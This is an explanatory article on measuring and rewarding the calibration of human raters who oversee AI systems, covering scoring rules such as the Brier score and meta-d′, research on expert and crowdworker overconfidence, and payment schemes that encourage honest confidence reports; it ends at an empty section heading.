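# Selecting and weighting human overseers of AI by calibration as well as accuracy

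## Accuracy, calibration and discrimination in a human rater

Developers of AI systems rely on the judgments of human raters to train their models and to check what the models produce. A rater may compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one, decide which of two models has won an argument, or review a model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. Developers usually choose raters for their accuracy (the share of their answers that are right) or for their agreement with other raters. Neither criterion measures calibration, the match between how sure raters are and how often they are right. A rater who claims 90% certainty is well calibrated if nine in ten of those answers are right, and overconfident if only six in ten are.

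Developers could consider calibration when picking raters, weighting their judgments and training them. Psychologists and forecasters have measured calibration for decades. They distinguish it from discrimination, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and a rater can have either property without the other.

### The people who oversee AI systems

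Crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, do much of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it uses them for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

Preference selection supplies the data for a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard design. The reward model gives two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and a logistic curve turns the difference into the probability that a person prefers the first answer: 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible, and the AI system then learns to produce answers that score high. Each training example consists of a chosen answer and a rejected one, so a choice the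 rater was certain of is recorded the same way as a guess.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to oversee AI on questions too hard for a person to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a rater also faces one source that may mislead. Their judges gave a probability for each answer, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other.

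Other raters confirm or overturn the output of models already in use. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority" but sets no measure of competence. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is one form of overconfidence.

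### What the terms mean

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal condition for perfect calibration. They wrote it for neural networks, but it applies to people without change:

P(the answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A rater is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at other confidence levels, such as 60% and 95%. Guo and colleagues note that nobody achieves this in practice, and that a finite sample allows only an approximate check. The usual method sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers.

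Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy. It is a coarser measure than calibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a rater states 90% confidence on half the items and 50% on the other half, and is right 70% of the time in each half. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 70%, so overconfidence is zero, even though every stated confidence level is off by 20 points.

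Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence ratings separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes one distribution of ratings for correct answers and another for incorrect answers. The further apart the two distributions are, the better the person discriminates, regardless of where they lie on the scale. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme example of a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every incorrect one, and so discriminates perfectly but is massively overconfident. Someone who knew about this habit could pick out every error, but would accept them all if they took the 99% at face value.

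One can measure discrimination on any scale that runs from less to more sure, but measuring calibration requires a scale whose numbers have a fixed meaning. Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of "4" has no fixed meaning outside its experiment, whereas one can check a stated probability of 0.7 against outcomes. In the debate experiment that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges rated their confidence from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those rated 75 or more and 75.0% of those rated 85 or more, though only 27.6% of judgments were rated 85 or more. These judges could therefore discriminate to a useful degree. They were also overconfident at the top of the scale if 85 meant an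 85% chance of being right, but the wording of the scale does not establish whether it did.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. For each answer, take the stated probability f that it is right, subtract the outcome c (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all answers:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − c)²

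Lower Brier scores are better, and a rater who is always right and always certain scores 0. A rater who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural benchmark on two-choice items. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that raters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a rater thinks an answer has probability q of being right and states f, the expected score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is smallest when f equals q.

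In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms. Group the answers by stated confidence. Group j holds N_j of the N answers, f_j is the confidence stated in it, a_j is the share of its answers that are right, and a is the rater's accuracy overall. Then

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution, where

- uncertainty = a(1 − a)
- reliability = (1/N) Σ N_j (f_j − a_j)²
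- resolution = (1/N) Σ N_j (a_j − a)²

Reliability is calibration error, so a low value is good. The term can be confusing because some psychologists use it to mean discrimination. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in their share of right answers. It is zero if that share is the same at every confidence level. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy here, and it is largest for a rater who is right half the time.

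Fleming and Lau give an example of poor calibration with perfect discrimination. A woman answers general knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every error. Her uncertainty is 0.24, her reliability 0.262 and her resolution 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.262, slightly worse than if she had said 50% to everything. Yet her confidence perfectly separates her correct answers from her errors. Her resolution is already at its maximum, because it depends on the share of correct answers in each confidence group and not on the confidence ratings themselves. More varied ratings would therefore not raise it, contrary to Fleming and Lau's suggestion.

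A Brier score reflects accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so a better score is weak evidence of better calibration unless the components are also reported. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy, and it presents both as changes in calibration. Part of each change may be a change in how often the judges were right. The paper's calibration plots show marked overconfidence at the upper end after consultancy, so worse calibration probably contributed to the rise to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 those judges would have scored by answering 50% every time.

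Expected calibration error, or ECE, leaves accuracy and discrimination out and measures calibration alone. Using the same bins, it averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (N_j/N) |a_j − f_j|

An ECE of 0.10 means that a rater's stated confidence differs from their actual share of correct answers by ten percentage points on average. It does not show whether the rater is overconfident or underconfident.

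### AUROC and meta-d′

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from a rater carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same rater, with a tie counting as half. At 0.5, the rater's confidence is no help in finding errors, and at 1, every wrong answer carries lower confidence than every right one. The curve plots, for each confidence cut-off, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. Psychologists often write AUROC2 to distinguish this use from the older one, which measures how well answers tell apart two states of the world.

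Habitually choosing high or low numbers does not affect a rater's AUROC as long as the order of the ratings stays the same, but the difficulty of the items does. People can more easily tell their successes from their failures on easy questions, so a rater given an easy batch will seem to have more self-knowledge than an equally able colleague. When Servajean and Servajean tested three language models on three tasks, AUROC2 had a rank correlation of 0.9 with task performance. A developer that selected raters by AUROC alone would partly be selecting them for accuracy a second time.

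Meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") corrects for this. The method models a rater who sorts items into two kinds and whose impressions of each kind form a bell curve. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, which measures how well the rater can do the task. An ideal observer would use all the evidence behind its answers when rating confidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the real person gave. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence that went into the answers, and a ratio of 0.7, in Fleming and Lau's reading, means that 30% of the evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence rating. The method assumes two-choice tasks and bell curves of equal width. Servajean and Servajean recommend it but caution that recent studies have challenged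 the belief that the ratio is fully independent of task performance and of general over- or underconfidence.

### Three raters

Three hypothetical raters answer a long series of two-choice items and state their confidence in each answer. Rater A is right 80% of the time and always states 99% confidence. Rater B is right 70% of the time. B states 90% confidence on half of the items and is right on 90% of them, and states 50% confidence on the rest and is right on half of them. Rater C is also right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence.

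| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 99% | 70% | 70% |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Reliability (calibration error) | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Almost all of A's Brier score comes from A's errors. A right answer at 99% confidence adds 0.0001 and a wrong one adds 0.9801. One in five of A's answers is wrong, so A's average is 0.196. B averages 0.09 on the items where B is sure and 0.25 on the others, which gives 0.170 overall. B therefore has the better Brier score, despite getting ten more items wrong in every hundred.

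A developer can use B's confidence to divide the work, accepting the half of B's answers that come with 90% confidence and sending the other half to someone else. A's confidence can't be used this way because it is 99% for every answer. If the developer has to take one answer per item and discards the confidence, as in the standard data for a reward model, A is the better choice because A is ten percentage points more accurate. The Brier score ranks the two correctly only for someone who uses the confidence as stated. Replacing each of A's 99% ratings with 80% would lower A's score to 0.160, which is better than B's.

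Calibration alone is a bad criterion for choosing raters. Rater C is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but reports the same confidence for every item, so that confidence can't be used to tell which of C's answers to trust. A person who flipped a coin for each item and reported 50% confidence would also be perfectly calibrated. A developer that ranked people by ECE would place B, C and the coin-flipper level and reject A, who is right more often than any of them.

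A rater who always reports the same confidence may still be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau mention people who rate every answer low out of shyness, though they can tell good answers from bad. Rater A may likewise have private doubts about some items and still say 99%. The ratings alone cannot show whether A is hiding doubts or failing to notice errors, and the two problems would need different remedies.

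The ranking of raters also depends on the scoring rule. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round of debate. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. Without the penalty for extra rounds, B averages −0.73, C −0.88 and A −1.34, where higher is better. A ranks second on the Brier score but last on this one, below even the −1 earned by always saying 50%.

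Forecasters usually apply Murphy's split to the event, such as whether it will rain or whether the first of two answers is correct, and not to the rater's own correctness. Suppose that each of the two answers is correct on half of the items and that each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item. The Brier scores stay the same, but uncertainty becomes 0.25 for everyone, and resolution becomes 0.09 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.04 for C. A now has the highest resolution because resolution in this sense includes the information in the answers themselves, and A's answers contain the most. This is also why A would overtake B once the stated confidence had been corrected.

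*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers scored these judgments against the unanimous verdict of three specialists and measured calibration and resolution separately, as forecasters do. One group practised with an AI system that displayed cautious probabilities. When its members later worked without the AI, their calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to about 0.041, while two groups that saw other displays did not improve. The first group's resolution rose by only 0.010, with no credible difference from the other groups. Its members had mostly learned to give less extreme probabilities overall and had learned little about which cells deserved doubt, which shows that people's calibration can improve while they remain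 little better at spotting their own mistakes.

A developer can measure calibration and consider it when hiring, give overconfident raters less weight, or train raters to judge their own certainty better. Hiring by Brier score would exclude Rater A, who is right most often. Giving A less weight would keep A's answers but reduce their influence. A trainer would try to get A to report 99% confidence less often, and would need to find out whether A can tell which answers deserve less confidence.

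## How far confidence and accuracy come apart in experts and crowdworkers

Most people in calibration experiments are overconfident, like the hypothetical Rater A, who claims 99% certainty and is right 80% of the time. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed seventy years of research on how well stated probabilities match outcomes and found overconfidence in most tasks, with weather forecasters as the main exception.

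### Hard questions and easy questions

Many of the laboratory experiments used general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Subjects picked an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Forty armed forces personnel at the Defense Intelligence School answered 50 such questions and were substantially overconfident. Employees of a research institute in Oregon and students in Britain produced very similar calibration curves. Stating odds instead of probabilities made no difference.

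How overconfident people are depends heavily on how hard the questions are, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that across 16 experiments accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two had a correlation of 0.91, so people were less confident on harder tests, but they adjusted too little. If the lowest confidence went with the lowest accuracy and the highest with the highest, people were 22 points overconfident on the hardest test and 6 points underconfident on the easiest. On a straight line between those extremes, confidence matches accuracy at a little over 80%.

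People who know less can also be nearly as confident as people who know more. When fifty psychology graduate students took a long test, the best-informed were right on 69% of the harder questions and stated 71% confidence on average. The worst-informed were far less accurate on those questions but still stated 68% confidence.

Part of the effect comes from the scale. Confidence on a two-choice question can only range from 50% to 100%, so people who are guessing can only err by being overconfident, and people who are always right can only err by being underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that people judge difficulty relative to the rest of the test. They gave a hard test to 48 people and an easy one to 45 others, and the calibration curves were essentially the same as those for hard and easy questions within one long test.

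On very hard tasks, confidence can be unrelated to accuracy. Subjects who judged whether European or Asian children had drawn a sketch were right 53% of the time, and those who predicted from a chart whether a stock would go up or down were right 47% of the time. Neither group showed any sign of calibration. A little knowledge can improve calibration. People who had studied ten handwriting samples labeled by country of origin correctly sorted 71% of new samples into European and American. They were much better calibrated than people who had studied samples without labels, who got 51% right.

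Averages over mixed material can hide the hard-easy effect. In a 1960 experiment by Clarke, five listeners identified spoken words through noise. They had practised rating their confidence on twelve tests of 75 items, scoring themselves after each test. They looked well calibrated overall, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clearer ones. A developer who checked only a rater's overall figures could miss the same pattern. Overconfidence is likely to be worst on the questions that are hardest to check, which are the ones debate is meant for.

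### Experts with and without regular feedback

Weather forecasters show that people can be well calibrated. The United States Weather Bureau collected forecasts of rain and snow from sites across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the period immediately after each forecast, and by 5 points for the most distant of three periods. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also concluded from American programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature.

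Forecasters had not always done so well. In 1951 eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts of rain or snow, and their probabilities were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this may have been hedging, since people are less likely to complain about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. In a later experiment, two forecasters gave the probability that the next day's high temperature would fall within a certain range, and they also consistently overstated it. Allan Murphy attributed the better results of the late 1960s to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to the data coming from their everyday work.

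Forecasters need many outcomes to judge their calibration, because they learn very little from one dry day after an 80% forecast of rain. If a rater says 80% but is right on only 60% of those answers, there is a one-in-six chance that eight or more of ten such answers will be right, which would give the rater no reason to change. The chance that 80 or more of 100 will be right is below one in 10,000. Forecasters get long runs because they answer the same kind of question every day, and they soon learn what happened. They also write down a probability each time, so they can check how often they were right when they said 80%, as well as how often they were right overall.

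Comparing forecasters with other professions does not isolate the effect of feedback, because forecasters also differ in their training, their instructions and the events they predict. The historical improvement could also have several causes.

Physicians usually see a more varied stream of cases, and may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. In an online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. If 6.4 meant a 64% chance of being right, they were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the harder cases. That reading of the scale is uncertain, but accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points while confidence fell by only 0.8 points on the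 10-point scale. More confident physicians requested fewer additional tests, so overconfidence could stop a doctor from finding an error.

Experience seems to improve physicians' diagnoses more than their knowledge of when they are right. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct but are you right* describes a study in which experienced faculty tended to diagnose better than residents, who are doctors in training. Yet faculty correctly judged whether their diagnoses were right in 64% of cases, and residents in 63%. Medical students did so in 78%, because the cases were far too hard for them and they knew it. A student who got every case wrong and doubted every diagnosis would score 100%, so the students' higher figure does not show that they were better at telling their correct diagnoses from their incorrect ones.

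In 1962 Oskamp gave 200 personality profiles of hospital patients to 28 psychology undergraduates, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists, and asked them to judge whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident, but underconfident on the easy profiles. The undergraduates were the most overconfident, with 78% confidence and 70% accuracy.

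When experts are better calibrated than novices, it may be mainly because they find the questions easier, rather than because they have thought more about the limits of their subject. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better in their own field.

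Political experts have a harder time learning from their forecasts than weather forecasters do. A forecast about a government or a war may take years to resolve, and the same question seldom comes up again. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts were overconfident, and simple statistical extrapolation outperformed them. They could also explain away a failure, for instance by saying only their timing was off.

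People are sometimes well calibrated on political questions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and Russia, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. The students were not foreign affairs experts and had no practice with probabilities, yet their 1,921 judgments were remarkably well calibrated over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues had no explanation for this. All the judgments concerned the same 15 outcomes, so the students' calibration could have looked quite different if a few had turned out the other way.

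### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are closer to the people who rate AI outputs. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They excluded people who misunderstood the instructions or rushed, which left 3,515 workers on a grammar test and 3,543 on a logical reasoning test. Each test had 20 questions with five possible answers each. Afterwards, the workers estimated how many questions they had got right.

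On grammar, the workers averaged 10.2 correct answers but thought they had 12.5, an overestimate of about 12 percentage points. On logic, they averaged 9.5 but thought they had 10.9, an overestimate of about 7 points. The hard-easy effect alone would predict a larger overestimate on logic, where scores were lower. But the workers also rated logic as more difficult, at 6.8 out of 10 against 5.6 for grammar. Overconfidence may therefore be greatest on tasks that are harder than they feel, and judging which of two fluent answers is better could be one of them.

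Workers received a flat $2 or $3 and no bonus for an accurate estimate, so they had little reason to think hard about it. However, Jansen and colleagues cite earlier work in which incentives did not make such estimates more accurate.

Online workers usually choose their own tasks, and they tend to take on work beyond their competence even when they want to protect their reputation. A developer therefore can't count on unsuitable raters to turn down the work.

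Most raters of AI systems judge answers they did not write, which may make them less overconfident. Lyon, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, asked 22 philosophy students and faculty members for 30 numerical ranges, such as the years between which a philosopher was born, and for the probability that each range contained the true value. On average 43% of their ranges did, and they were overconfident by 23.7 percentage points. Each participant then gave probabilities for another person's ranges without seeing that person's confidence, and overconfidence fell to 9.4 points.

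Lyon and colleagues call for replication, and earlier evidence is mixed. In experiments, Koehler found that observers could be more overconfident about an answer than the person who gave it, apparently because only that person had considered alternatives. Lyon and colleagues avoided this problem because all their participants answered the questions before judging others' answers. Raters who read an AI system's answer without first attempting the question are more like Koehler's observers.

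### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, a pattern now called the Dunning-Kruger effect. On one logical reasoning test, the bottom quarter performed at around the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need much the same knowledge to recognize a right answer as to give one. If they are right, a developer's worst raters will also be the least aware of their errors. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists reports of the effect among medical residents, tournament chess players and hospital lab technicians. It also describes a 2021 study in which the people worst at telling fake news from real news had little awareness of their failures.

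The usual graph, which plots the average self-estimate for each quarter of the scores, can show low scorers overestimating themselves and high scorers underestimating themselves even if everyone has equally little self-knowledge. Suppose all participants place themselves at the 65th percentile, whatever their skill. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, overestimates itself by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is the 87.5th, underestimates itself by 22.5. If people generally believe they are better than average, that is enough to make the error larger at the bottom.

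Luck makes the pattern stronger. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they made unlucky guesses. Their self-estimates may reflect their usual ability but look inflated next to their low scores. The reverse happens at the top. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and researchers can remove it by using one set of questions to sort people by skill and another to measure how far they overestimate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, identify the limits of the scale as another cause, since someone with the lowest possible score cannot underestimate it.

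Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested the effect without relying on the usual graph. If people with low ability judge their own ability less accurately, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the overall trend, and the trend should be curved. The researchers had 929 members of the public rate their own intelligence and take a reasoning test, and found no significant difference in scatter and an essentially straight trend. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they had converted the self-ratings to a common scale. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reports that a reanalysis with Hiller's preferred conversion again found no evidence for the effect. Research on other skills, including *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, has also cast doubt on it.

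Jansen and colleagues did find a curve in their much larger samples of crowdworkers. They compared two models of how people estimate their own scores. In both, a worker combines a prior belief about their ability with an impression of whether each answer was right. An error rate ε is the chance that such an impression is wrong, so 0 means perfect knowledge and 0.5 means guessing. One model gives everyone the same ε. The other builds in the Dunning-Kruger effect by letting ε fall as the score rises:

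ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

The Dunning-Kruger model fitted better on both tests. On logical reasoning, the best fit was ε₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.15, so someone with no correct answers could only guess whether each answer was right, while someone with a perfect score would still misjudge 35% of their answers. On grammar, ε fell from 0.45 to 0.35. The statistical evidence for a difference is strong, but the difference is slight, since letting ε vary reduced the models' squared error by only 1.0% on grammar and 1.6% on logic.

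The two research groups could disagree because the effect is so small. Before their main study, Jansen and colleagues ran simulations in which samples of 4,000 favoured the Dunning-Kruger model about 82% to 85% of the time. A study of 929 people could easily miss a curve of that size, although it also used a different test and a different kind of self-rating.

A single estimate of a total score is a crude measure of self-knowledge, since someone can get the total right by luck. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, collected confidence ratings for individual answers. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 pattern puzzles to measure their skill, then another 90 in which participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each answer. At the end, participants estimated their overall score and rank. These final estimates showed the familiar pattern in which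 less skilled people tended to overestimate their rank more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overestimation.

In the ratings of individual answers, by contrast, poor performers were less confident on average than good performers. People at every level gave similarly low ratings to their wrong answers, but good performers were much more confident in their right answers than poor performers were. Poor performers' ratings were therefore worse at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Meta-d′ had a correlation of 0.66 with d′, the measure of performance, but efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) had no clear relation to performance. Poor performers had less information than everyone else but used it about as well.

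Both groups of researchers conclude that weak performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. They disagree about whether this causes the overestimates, and McIntosh and colleagues have the better evidence because they measured confidence answer by answer and measured skill on separate puzzles. The agreement is more useful to a developer than the dispute, because it implies that selecting accurate raters will also select somewhat for discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in meta-d′ unexplained, so a test of accuracy cannot replace a test of discrimination.

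Poor performers' confidence ratings were not probabilities, so their lower confidence does not show that they were well calibrated. The graduate students in the 1976 review did state probabilities, and the worst-informed among them were less confident on hard questions than the best-informed, but not by nearly enough. These findings apply only to people working alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reports that people with AI help still overestimate themselves, but the difference between weak and strong performers shrinks or disappears.

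### Calibration from one task to the next

Selecting raters for calibration works only if raters who are well calibrated on the selection test are also well calibrated on the job. The evidence suggests that calibration carries over only partly.

Calibration varies from person to person. In an early experiment on detecting faint signals, four observers completed 1,200 trials each, and only one was even remotely well calibrated. Among the 22 philosophers, overconfidence about their own ranges had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Some of that spread is noise, because with 30 questions and a success rate of 43%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points.

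The same person's calibration can also differ between tasks. Pitz asked 38 students about the populations of various countries, which they found hard, and about the grades they would get in a course, which they found easier. The calibration curves for the two tasks were clearly different, as the hard-easy effect predicts. A straight line through the extremes of the 16 experiments gives a stated confidence of about 72% for someone who is right 60% of the time, and about 85% for someone who is right 90% of the time. One rater could therefore appear 12 points overconfident on a hard batch and 5 points underconfident on an easy one without any change in their habits. A developer that tested two similar raters on batches of different difficulty might wrongly reject the one with the harder batch.

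Some evidence suggests that calibration is a more general skill or trait. Adams and Adams found in 1961 that feedback on calibration could improve people's calibration on a new task. Eight people received feedback for four days while they estimated proportions of coloured dots, judged whether statements were true and lifted weights blindfolded. On the fifth day they judged the relation between pairs of words, and they were better calibrated than eight people who had received no feedback. In a separate group of 56 students taking a psychology exam, calibration error correlated with fear of failure (r = 0.36), but knowledge of the subject did not.

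Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better probabilities and found that the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. About a third of their subjects already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. Testing might help a developer find such people, but good results on one task would not guarantee good results on another.

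Discrimination, the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones, also can't be assumed to carry over from one task to another. McIntosh and colleagues found that people who did better on the first 48 puzzles tended to have higher meta-d′ on the later ones, with a correlation of 0.50. But the puzzles were all of one kind, and people's skill at them was stable, so the result does not show that someone who can spot their own errors in pattern puzzles can also spot them when comparing chatbot answers. A selection test should therefore use the same kind of material as the job, at a similar level of difficulty, and the developer should test raters again when either changes.

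## Measuring a rater's calibration

To measure calibration, a developer asks raters for the probability that each of their answers is correct, mixes gold items (questions with known answers) into their ordinary work, and compares the probabilities they gave on those items with how often they were right. The comparison can mislead if the developer words the probability question badly, pays raters for the wrong thing, or uses too few gold items or unsuitable ones.

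### Asking for confidence

Raters should state their confidence as a probability. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared pairs of AI answers to coding prompts and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Such ratings cannot show overconfidence, because "high" does not correspond to a specific probability. When there are two choices, a developer can ask raters for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the first answer is correct. This one number gives both the rater's choice and their confidence.

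Items with many possible labels need more than a single number from each rater. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 crowdworkers to identify small, blurry images. Each worker gave the most probable label and its probability, could add a second label, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. Models trained on these answers from about six people per image performed about as well as models trained on single-label votes from about 51 people per image, but each answer took much longer to give than a single label. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, report that asking for a single number, how likely a statement is, takes no more effort than asking for a category. They also stretched the scale near 0 and 1, where people are especially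 sensitive to small differences.

The meaning of a rater's confidence estimate depends on how the question is worded. Collins and colleagues asked workers to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, which can make answers more representative. But a rater who is sure of an unusual answer should give a high probability of being right and a low probability that others will agree. To measure calibration, a developer needs the probability of being right for each answer, and an estimate at the end of a batch can't replace it. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, predicted that people's confidence in single answers would differ systematically from their estimates of how many of the last 50 they got right, and two experiments confirmed this.

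Raters should commit to an answer and a probability before they see anyone else's view, because a probability given afterwards partly reflects the other person's judgment. A developer who wants to know how raters use advice can ask for a second probability after they have seen it, and keep both.

### Paying for honest reports

Raters may exaggerate their confidence to look competent. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, removes the financial reason to do so. Suppose that a developer pays 10 cents for each gold item, minus 10 cents times the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A rater who privately believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect the following:

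| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 cents | 7.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 70% | 9.1 cents | 5.1 cents | 7.9 cents |
| 80% | 9.6 cents | 3.6 cents | 7.8 cents |
| 100% | 10 cents | 0 cents | 7.0 cents |

The honest report earns the most because the developer squares the gap. If the developer instead deducted 10 cents times the unsquared gap, the honest report would earn an average of 5.8 cents, less than the average of 7 cents for a report of 100%.

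The incentive is weak for small exaggerations, since saying 80% instead of 70% costs a tenth of a cent. It also cannot help people who sincerely overestimate how often they are right. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1982 review in which rewards, clearer instructions and warnings all failed to eliminate overconfidence. Payment by a proper scoring rule mainly protects against deliberate misreporting, but it is practical on crowdsourcing platforms. *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?* describes its use for two prediction tasks on Mechanical Turk.

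Developers should pay for each item separately, without a pass mark. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a bonus for raters who pass a test on gold items. When the test is more reliable, raters in the model cut their effort until they are only just good enough to pass. A pass mark on the Brier score would also remove its protection against exaggeration, because a rater who expected to fall short would have the best chance of passing by claiming 100% confidence.

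Paying raters for a low expected calibration error (ECE) gives them a reason to hedge. Rater B from the earlier example is perfectly calibrated, with 90% confidence on half the items and 50% on the rest. On 100 random gold items, B's honest reports would produce an average ECE of about 0.045 from chance alone. If B said 70% every time, the average would fall to about 0.037, and the developer could no longer tell B's reliable answers from B's guesses.

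*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that all previously known calibration measures have this flaw. Raters who replace every probability with their average probability never score worse on these measures, whatever the outcomes, and often score better. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) points out that removing the incentive to lie is not enough to make a measure useful, since a measure that gave everyone zero would also do that.

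Hartline and colleagues' alternative splits the answers into two groups at a confidence cut-off. Within each group, it adds up the differences between confidence and outcome and squares the total. The score is the sum of the two squares divided by the square of the number of answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On 100 random gold items, B would average 0.0017 by reporting honestly and 0.0021 by always saying 70%, so hedging no longer improves B's score. For most developers, paying raters by the Brier score and using calibration error only for diagnosis is simpler.

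### How many gold items a rater needs

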